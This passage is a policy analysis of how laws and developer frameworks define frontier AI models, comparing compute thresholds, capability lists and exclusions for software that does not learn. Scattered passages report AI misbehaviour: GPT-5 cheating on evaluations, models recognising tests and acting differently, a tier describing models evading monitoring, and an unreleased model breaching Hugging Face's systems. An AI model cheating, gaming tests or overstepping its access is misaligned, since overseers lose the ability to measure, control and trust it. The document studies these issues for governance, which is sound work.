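Google's framework, for example, covers a new model whose capabilities are near those of Google's best, so Google tests it before release. If the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google considers the risk acceptable and the framework requires no further safeguards. One critical capability level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Before releasing a model that reached this level, Google would have to assess the risk that remained after safeguards, using a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It would have to do the same before some high-risk internal uses. Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

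In a report on its members' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum divides this last stage in two. An enabling capability threshold identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario involving biological weapons. A company can still release a covered model with such an ability if the safeguards meet a second threshold, for acceptable deployment.

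OpenAI's two documents set nearly the same capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons but apply it to different sets of models, which shows that scope and thresholds can vary independently. The second tier for this risk in the Frontier Governance Framework covers models that give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, uses almost the same words.

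A mistake about scope can be harder to notice than a mistake about a threshold, because the developer may never test a model it considers out of scope. For example, a specialised biology model that only designs proteins is not general-purpose, so the Seoul, Forum and Google definitions all exclude it, however dangerous its designs might be. METR quotes one framework, from the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, that addresses this gap. G42 calls it critical to develop ways of reducing the risks from biological design tools, although it notes that there is less research on them.

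METR found capability thresholds in 9 of the 12 frameworks it examined, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

### Why a company may keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for legal compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law or goes further.

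One reason for the split is that companies and legislators define the risks differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's statute sets a much lower threshold, which a single incident causing $1 billion in damage can meet. If a model by itself carried out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage and killed nobody, the harm could be catastrophic under the statute but probably not under the policy. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, but none of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 of the voluntary policy is specifically about them.

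The law may also require a company to address a risk it does not yet know how to measure. The EU's code of practice requires developers to consider harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and OpenAI's legal document includes it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. According to METR, the Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, a list that does not include manipulation.

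A voluntary policy is also easier to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The first dropped a commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. A company can also revise the framework that SB 53 requires, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

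Because SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, the company has an undesirable incentive to include only what it is sure of achieving and to leave its higher ambitions in its voluntary policy. Readers may then wrongly assume that the stricter voluntary policy is binding. The law still limits what that policy can say, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

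Anthropic recommends a different scope for legislation than the one in its own policy. In a June proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Anthropic can decide for itself whether its new model is significantly riskier than its last one, but a law that left this decision to developers could let companies that don't want to be covered exempt themselves.

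### Models that fall under only one document

Suppose OpenAI trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and it turns out to be mediocre. The Frontier Governance Framework would cover it because of its compute, but the Preparedness Framework might not if the model has no plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. OpenAI would still have to assess the model and publish a transparency report before releasing it in California. This extra work would have little benefit to safety, though a weak model should be quick to assess.

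A small distilled model could have the opposite problem. If OpenAI trained one with 9 × 10^23 operations and it could help a novice make a biological weapon, the Preparedness Framework would require safeguards before release. But the model would fall below California's compute threshold, and the EU would not presume that it posed a systemic risk. If OpenAI released the model without the safeguards, it would break its own policy without breaching its duty under SB 53 to follow its legal framework. A competitor with no voluntary policy would not have promised to add safeguards at all.

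A developer's policy and the law can also differ on models used only inside the company. Suppose Anthropic trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its own engineers, and the model is no riskier than those in its last risk report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy does not require the next report to include the model. It is still a frontier model under California's SB 53, because the law's definition does not depend on public release, and Anthropic's duty to manage any catastrophic risk from using the model internally comes from that law.

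## What follows when a frontier definition lists capabilities

Legislators could define frontier models by the abilities they fear instead of by training compute. Such a law might cover any general-purpose model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems without human help, or do most of an AI company's research. The list would work like a developer's capability thresholds, but it would also determine which models the law covered.

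### Why a list fits the harm

If a frontier definition listed capabilities, a developer's duties would depend on the harm its model could do. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), warns that compute thresholds can miss small models with harmful abilities and give evaluators too many large, benign ones to test. A capability list would avoid both mistakes, because it would cover a small distilled model that could help make a pathogen and exclude a large one that was no use to an attacker.

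This argument gets stronger when models improve for reasons other than larger training runs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe such a period in 2025. Leading systems went from answering about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts in more than 100 fields, to about 25%, largely without larger runs. METR found something similar at Anthropic in 2026. It was confident that the company's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

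The Forum also considers risk thresholds, which limit the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators use them to limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they rely on decades of accident records, and AI has nothing comparable. Testers can check whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen, so the Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. It concedes that an ability alone does not show how dangerous a model is, since that also depends on how people use the model after release.

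### Abilities that appear after training starts

Some precautions have to start before training, when a developer can only forecast a model's abilities. For example, security measures that began after the final tests would not stop thieves from copying the model's parameters during training.

Suppose a developer tests a model on days 30 and 60 of a 90-day training run and finds it useless for planning cyberattacks. If the ability emerges on day 75, the model spends at least 15 days on computers secured only for a harmless model. More frequent tests would shorten that period but take more staff time and computing power.

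A law could instead apply to abilities that a developer expects a model to have. The developer might base this forecast on smaller models or on the trend across earlier ones, and could overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities. Even recent progress can be hard to see. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's data on its own pace of development arrive late, so the company might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

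A model can also gain capabilities after release, when users connect it to new tools or fine-tune it. A definition that lists capabilities may therefore start to cover a model months after its developer finished the last required test.

A list of capabilities can't determine in advance which training runs need precautions. The Forum suggests using compute as an initial filter and then examining the models above the threshold. That would give developers notice, but it would miss small distilled models. A legislature could cover some of these by requiring developers to test any model distilled from one that already has a listed capability.

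### How testers measure an ability

Testers first turn a feared harm into tasks they can score safely. To study cyberattacks, for example, they might ask a model to break into a mock company network. They often use a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability. They then give it tools, well-designed prompts and several attempts, and sometimes fine-tune it on similar tasks. Testers use the term "elicitation" for this effort to bring out a model's best performance.

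A low score shows only what the model did with the help and attempts it was given. Suppose a model fails a break-in task 30 times in a row. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would do that about 4% of the time, so the result does not rule out a 10% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of succeeding at least once. This matters most for tasks such as hacking, where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked.

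Better tools can affect a model's score even more than extra attempts, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had.

High scores can mislead too. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has it. A model may also cheat. Before GPT-5's release, METR used another AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the measurements might be misleading,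 so its confidence depended partly on OpenAI's answers.

Tests are even less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that some of its models had done so, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The company's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety report that accompanies a new model) also described more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

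This is a particular problem for any list that includes deception. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. Such a model might therefore look like a lower-tier one in tests.

The wording of a law determines who has the burden of proof, given this uncertainty about a model's abilities. If the law covers models that "can" help a novice make a weapon, a regulator may have to prove that a model has this ability. A law that instead covers every model whose developer cannot show that it lacks the ability will cover more dangerous models but also many harmless ones, and the developer will have to pay for the proof.

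### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Even a developer with full access to its own records can struggle to tell whether it has crossed a threshold. The best-documented example is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which it added to its voluntary policy in October 2024. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI development so much that every other danger on its list would arrive very quickly.

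Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. From March 2025 the threshold had two versions, and the lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company replaced both with the ability to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company revised the definition in April and again in July.

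Under the July version, Anthropic can cross the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

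Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so a doubled rate means a factor of 81 in one year, not 18.

The acceleration test describes how fast a company is improving its models and doesn't require any model to have a particular ability. A legislator who copied it would know which companies to regulate but not which of their models.

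Judging by its own figures, Anthropic had probably not passed the replacement test by August 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's measured AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

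The acceleration test caused more disagreement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed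 that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic's progress up to October. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

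A threshold of exactly two falls inside that interval, so the benchmark data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The comparison period also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, progress without AI would have been slower, and the true ratio would be higher than 1.9. If the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped exceeded the average for METR's period, the ratio would be lower.

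Other measures give much larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, Infobae reports. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Neither figure shows that the models were improving 12 or 45 times as fast. According to Anthropic's policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

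Anthropic changed its position within days. In a stock-market filing on 2 November, it said it might imminently meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, based on future models, not current ones. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, again because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The words "observe or expect" in its policy allowed it to count expected progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. If the policy had required observed progress, Cotra and the company might have disagreed about whether it applied.

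### Who decides whether a model qualifies

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected most of the evidence and decided when its models had crossed it. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each risk report. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers models beyond the threshold and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can also request a review.

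METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule Anthropic, which also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the decision by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

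A developer may also have a reason not to recognise a dangerous ability. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its earlier policies created this incentive, because crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The 2026 policy weakened the incentive, but partly by turning some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. A law with heavy duties would bring the incentive back unless someone other than the developer decided whether a threshold had been crossed.

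Anyone applying a definition that lists capabilities would need a great deal of information. To assess one threshold at one company, METR spent about 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 staff and wrote roughly 100 pages. More evidence might not produce agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software.

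### Abilities missing from the list

A list covers only the abilities it names, and OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how much those can vary between documents. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline "medium" for persuasion. Under the framework, OpenAI could not have released a model that rated "high" even with safeguards.

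Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would address the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. After that, no model could reach a threshold in the framework by being persuasive.

OpenAI's 2026 compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, lists harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers of ability for it, although it sets three for each of the other main risks. A developer can therefore list a risk without specifying any ability that would trigger safeguards.

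OpenAI has a reasonable argument for relying on monitoring after release. An influence campaign depends on fake accounts, audiences and timing, which a test of one model may not capture. But a developer can monitor only the copies it runs, not those that others have stolen or legally downloaded.

Anthropic's list has changed too. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had been assessing them. NDTV Profit reports that the company still told investors it had limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. A careful developer can choose to act on an ability missing from its list, but a law based on the same list would not require less careful developers to act on it.

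Legislators could add a general clause covering any other ability that posed a similar risk. This would cover unforeseen dangers, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them. The EU's code of practice combines the two approaches by naming four risks that every developer who signs it must assess and requiring them to look for others.

### Fixed and relative levels

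Legislators also have to decide how capable a model must be for the law to cover it. They can set a fixed level or compare each model with the best available. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 60, 75 and 90 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. One law covers every model that scores at least 60. Another covers models "near or above the best", which it defines as no more than 10 points behind the leader.

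| Time | Highest score | Covered with a fixed level of 60 | Covered if near or above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of model A | 60 | A | A |
| Release of model B | 75 | A and B | B |
| Release of model C | 90 | A, B and C | C |

Under the relative law, model A leaves the category when model B is released, although A's capabilities have not changed. This resembles the AI effect, in which people stop calling a program "AI" even though it works as well as before. The change may be reasonable if governments have prepared for the kind of attack that A makes possible, or if B offers attackers the same help. But A's instructions for an attack remain as accurate as before, and a criminal may well choose A if anyone can download it and B has strong safeguards.

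A relative standard also depends on which models count. METR's assessment identified three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. In the example, if a company had already trained model C but kept it secret, outsiders would think the law covered B. But if the standard counted unreleased models, B would already have left the category, and B's developer might not know.

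Under the fixed law, the category keeps growing. If ten developers each released two models a year above the level, the law would cover 60 models after three years, unless developers withdrew the older ones. Eventually most general-purpose models might qualify, and the word "frontier" would no longer describe them. This growth is acceptable for a duty to maintain safeguards, since model A needs them for as long as people can misuse it, but a fixed level is a poor basis for expensive investigations of new dangers, which are most useful for the newest models. A law could therefore use a fixed level to decide which models need safeguards and a relative level to decide which need detailed assessments.

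Some developers measure the help a model provides against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for weapons, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The choice of baseline date can change which models cross the threshold. Suppose novices complete 5% of the steps in a laboratory exercise with 2021 tools, 25% with model A, 35% with B and 45% with C, and the threshold is an improvement of 15 percentage points. Compared with 2021, all three models cross it. If testers instead compare each model with the tools available just before it, A still crosses with a 20-point gain, but B and C add only 10 points each and do not. Model C, the most dangerous of the three, would then fall below the threshold because a slightly less dangerous model already existed.

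### Revising the list

Maldonado proposes that Congress tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to write a capability-based definition and update it regularly in consultation with companies. The center could add new capabilities, remove ones that no longer mattered and replace tests that models had learned to recognise. A single federal definition might also keep state laws from diverging.

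Changing the list would make the law less predictable for developers, since a company might plan a model under one list and release it under another. But an agency that changed the list too slowly would lose much of the benefit of updating it. Anthropic revised its own threshold for automated research twice in less than five months in 2026, which suggests that the list may need frequent changes. If the center consulted companies, it would learn things it doesn't know, but they would have influence over which of their models the law covered. Legislators may not want to delegate the decision at all, and California's legislators chose to keep it when they wrote SB 53.

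The center would also need to test unreleased models or rely on evaluators who could. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but the companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A public body with the legal power to demand evidence would depend less on the companies' goodwill, but it would have to protect commercial secrets, compete with AI companies for staff, and finish its tests before the models became obsolete.

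## What follows when a frontier definition excludes systems that do not learn

If a law defines frontier AI by a list of dangerous abilities, a company has to find out what its products can do. If the law excludes software that does not learn, the company can skip that work for many products, because an engineer can usually tell from the design records whether any part of a product was trained.

Excluding systems that do not learn lets a company rule out software before testing it for dangerous abilities. Suppose a company sells 400 software products and an engineer needs half a day to check each one for trained parts, or 200 working days in total. If 350 products have no trained parts, the company has 50 left to consider. Testing a product for a dangerous ability takes much longer than half a day. METR spent about 11 weeks on a single threshold at Anthropic. The exclusion also keeps databases,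 payroll software and network tools out of rules that legislators wrote for general-purpose models.

These savings depend on the test being simple to apply. The European Commission says that it is impossible to list every system inside or outside its definition of AI, and that each system must be assessed on its own architecture and functions. A company applying the EU's wording to a borderline product would therefore need legal as well as technical advice.

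The exclusion also removes fewer products as developers add small learned parts to ordinary ones, as Stockfish's developers did. If 300 of the 400 products added a learned spam filter or text predictor, the exclusion would remove only 100. A requirement that the system can do many unrelated tasks would still remove nearly all 400.

### Definitions that already require training

Excluding systems that do not learn would add nothing in California, New York and Illinois, because their shared definition of a frontier model already excludes untrained programs. The same is true of Google's framework.

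A law that loosely excluded "systems that do not learn" could do harm, because a developer could argue that it excluded a finished language model. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so the model does not learn while people use it. The EU avoided this problem by making adaptation after release optional in its definition of an AI system. A frontier law would need to refer to how developers made the system, not to whether it still learns.

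Excluding systems that do not learn makes a difference only where a definition, like the one in the Seoul commitments, does not mention training. Anthropic's capability thresholds apply to "AI systems" with certain abilities and name no technique, although the risk reports that apply those thresholds cover the company's models. If a legislature copied the thresholds alone, it would have to decide whether a hand-written program could cross one.

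### The model and the code around it

Agents are harder to classify because part of every agent does not learn. Hermanns and colleagues describe an AI model as something people cannot use directly until a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. The finished product is an AI system. In 2024, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were both systems built around GPT-4. The EU's AI Act regulates both models and systems but does not define "AI model".

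If a law applied the exclusion to each component, it would not cover an agent's hand-written code, even though that code determines which websites the agent can open and whether it can spend money. The law would cover that code if it applied the exclusion to the whole product, because the product also contains a trained model.

Developers' frameworks mostly cover models but provide for testing them with tools attached. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

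OpenAI applied this approach to Astra, the first model it placed at its critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. It does not need a person to guide each step. OpenAI applied the critical label to the model, although the ability behind that label depends partly on the tools.

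The same question affects how closely a company guards a model. Google expects any substantial speed-up of AI research by AI to come from models integrated with researchers' workflows, not from a model alone. Someone who stole only the model would gain less, which Google counts as a reason against the most expensive security. On a scale from the research organisation RAND, it recommends security level 3 for a model that can substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work.

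Hand-written code can also make a model safer. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the breach as one reason for changes to OpenAI's safety practices. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models behind network barriers that cut them off from the internet. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and considers at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An assessment that ignored all software that does not learn would miss these barriers as well as the tools that can make a model dangerous.

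### New code around an unchanged model

Suppose an old model has an 80% chance of completing each of the ten steps in a break-in, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It succeeds on 0.8^10, or about 11%, of attempts. A programmer then writes code that detects a failed step and lets the model try that step once more. If the two tries are independent, each step now succeeds 96% of the time. The whole break-in then succeeds on 0.96^10, or about 66%, of attempts, although the model's parameters and training compute have not changed.

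This improvement comes from code outside the model, so a model that was below a compute threshold stays below it. If the model was above the threshold, the developer may already have published its transparency report. California requires another report for a new or substantially modified model, but the outside code may not count as a modification.

OpenAI's voluntary framework addresses the problem by covering agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including significant agents that only employees use. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as important new features or permission to fine-tune it. In its compliance document, OpenAI says it will update its report on a model subject to EU law if the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases the risk.

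Google usually checks a model for new abilities after further training, so new code alone may not prompt a check. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This margin allows for some improvement between assessments, but a jump from 11% to 66% could exceed it. Google also monitors its models after release, which may reveal such a jump.

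Anthropic promises a separate analysis for significantly more capable models, but a new agent built around an old model might not trigger it because the model is the same. If the model is public, the next regular risk report would still cover it, but people might use the agent for up to six months before that report appeared.

An outside company could also build the agent from a downloaded model. The developers' voluntary policies would not bind that company, and it would not be a frontier developer under California law unless it had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model of its own.

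### Programs that a model writes

The exclusion is hardest to apply when a trained model writes a program that does not learn. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, May 2026) documents several examples. Jiayi Weng maintains software that simulates game environments and wanted a lightweight way to test them, so he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write programs that could play the games without a neural network.

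One of the games was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Codex worked out where the game stored the positions of the ball and paddle, then wrote a program that used rules to predict where the ball would land. It ran the program, examined recordings of the failures and rewrote the code.

An early version scored 387 points and then got stuck, repeatedly returning the ball along a path that hit no bricks. Codex added a rule that shifted the paddle's aim after a long period without points, which raised the score to 507. Another rule, for fast, low balls, raised it to 839. After further adjustments, the program reached 864, the highest possible score. It has no trained parameters and does not learn as it plays, and a programmer can read all its rules.

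Weng calls this process "heuristic learning", and the name suggests a problem with excluding "non-learning" systems. The finished program does not learn, but experience shaped it, because Codex used the scores and recordings to decide which rules to change. If a law excluded programs that were not trained on data, a court would have to decide whether Codex's repeated rewriting counted as training. The rewriting probably would not count under the usual technical meaning, since nobody adjusted a model's parameters.

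The EU's exclusion of rules defined "solely by natural persons" does not cover this program, because Codex devised the rule about shifting the paddle's aim. To count as AI, the program must also "infer". The European Commission describes basic data processing as following rules that people programmed, without learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". Codex derived the rules from the results of play while building the program, so the program is probably an AI system under the guidelines.

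Under the stricter reading by Hermanns and colleagues, a system must infer its own method, and it is less clear whether the finished Breakout program does. The program applies a method that Codex had already worked out, so the answer depends on whether Codex's work counts as part of the system's own inference.

It also makes more sense to read "defined" as "decided" than as "typed", because coding agents now write much ordinary software. If it meant "typed", a payroll calculator would lose the exclusion whenever a coding agent wrote its code. An employer who tells an agent to pay time and a half after 40 hours has defined that rule. Nobody told Codex to shift the paddle's aim, so no person defined that rule.

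| Wording of the exclusion | Breakout program | Payroll calculator typed by a coding agent | Language model with fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that does not learn during use | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Software not trained on data | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Software whose rules people alone defined | Not excluded | Excluded, if "defined" means "decided" | Not excluded |

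The Breakout program plays one game, so no frontier definition would cover it, however a court read these words. The issue would be more serious if a frontier model wrote a program that could break into computers. That program might run on a laptop without the model, and its own training compute would be zero. A frontier law could require the developer to test whether its model can write such programs and to restrict requests for them. Once criminals had a copy, governments would have to rely on computer-crime law.

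### Capable systems without learning

The main argument for technique-neutral wording is that it still works if legislators wrongly predict how developers will build future systems. The European Commission notes that, under the EU's recital, the definition should have "the flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments" in AI. EU lawmakers have misjudged those developments before. According to Hermanns and colleagues, the EU originally meant the AI Act for systems with a limited number of purposes, and added general-purpose models after the arrival of large language models in late 2022 surprised it.

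Hermanns and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that the Act should apply to complex rule-based systems because they can create risks typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency. This argument concerns systems that already exist. It is stronger for laws on benefits or hiring than for laws on frontier models, because a rule-based system can be opaque even if it can do few things.

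Weng suggests that coding agents might make much more capable rule-based systems possible. An agent can keep testing and rewriting rules at much lower cost than the people who maintained expert systems, and Weng proposes this as a candidate for the next major approach in AI. In one experiment, a program that Codex wrote controlled a simulated four-legged robot about as well as neural networks commonly do.

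The usual reply is that nobody is close to building a highly capable general system without learning. Weng's own post supports this. Weng cannot imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with ordinary code and no neural network. In the harder Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one run scored 400 points by following an essentially fixed sequence of 86 actions that responded little to what happened in the game.

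The European Commission says that systems based on predefined rules cannot handle situations as complex as those a self-driving car faces. The best-known attempt to build broad intelligence by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team entered millions of facts and rules about everyday life, but Cyc could never do nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models can.

Weng's programs are also weak evidence that developers could do without learning altogether, because a trained model wrote them. They show that a program that does not learn can contain some learned ability.

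Technique-neutral wording lets a law cover future systems that do not learn. If the law applies only to systems that match the best language models across many tasks, this wording brings in no existing hand-written program. It may bring in conventional tools if the law lists narrow abilities, because those tools may already have them.

### Four products from one company

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has four products:

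- a new general-purpose model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computers;
- a small general-purpose model, distilled from the first with 9 × 10^23 operations, that keeps much of this ability;
- a conventional vulnerability scanner, which uses hand-written rules to look for known flaws and feeds programs malformed data to uncover new ones;
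- an old general-purpose model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, that could not carry out such attacks until the company put it in a new agent.

The ability listed in the table is finding exploitable flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Testers assess the old model together with its new code.

| Definition | New large model | Small distilled model | Scanner | Old model in a new agent |
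|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's compute and generality tests | In | Out | Out | Out |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | In | Out, unless the Commission designates it | Out | In |
| Any system trained on data | In | In | Out | In |
| Listed ability only | In | In | In | In |
| Listed ability and many unrelated tasks | In | In | Out | In |
| Listed ability, excluding software not trained on data | In | In | Out | In |
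| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | In | In | Out | In |

The third definition gives sensible results for these four products, but it would also cover the company's spam filter. An exclusion alone cannot limit a frontier definition to the most capable products.

The scanner is a problem only for the definition that consists solely of a listed ability. Requiring software to exploit flaws as well as find them would exclude most scanners, but not every conventional tool. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a DARPA contest in which machines found, exploited and repaired flaws without human help. It relied mainly on hand-written methods for analysing programs. Mayhem did much of what a carelessly worded list of abilities would describe, although the contest used specially written software on a simplified operating system and so did not show that Mayhem could attack well-protected real systems.

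A law could also compare each product with the tools people already have. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if people could not cause the same harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. Google measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, so its baseline includes the scanner, which is not generative AI. A regulator using OpenAI's test would have to decide whether a scanner released in 2026 counts as an existing tool.

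The duties also differ. California's law would require the company to apply its safety framework to the new large model, publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It would require none of this for the other three products.

Under its voluntary framework, OpenAI would assess both models and the new agent. If the distilled model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI would have to protect it from theft during development and add safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI would also need safeguards against the model's misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI does not ordinarily require extra measures for a model distilled from one below the "High" level, but the larger model here is above it.

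The new large model might be at the "Critical" level. For a model at that level, version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached higher levels of risk.

Mistakes about the four products would have different consequences. Leaving out the distilled model is especially dangerous if anyone can download it, because the company cannot take back the copies. If the law leaves out the agent, the company can still withdraw it or remove its tools, as long as it runs on the company's own computers. If the law includes a large model that proves harmless, the company has to do some testing and write a report.

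Including the vulnerability scanner in the frontier definition could make other people less safe. Suppose hospitals and banks use it to look for newly published flaws, and a law delays each update by three months while the company tests the scanner for dangerous abilities. Attackers would have three more months to exploit those flaws. OpenAI lists vulnerability scanning among the ordinary controls that protect its own models, so a frontier law that restricted scanners could weaken the security it also requires.

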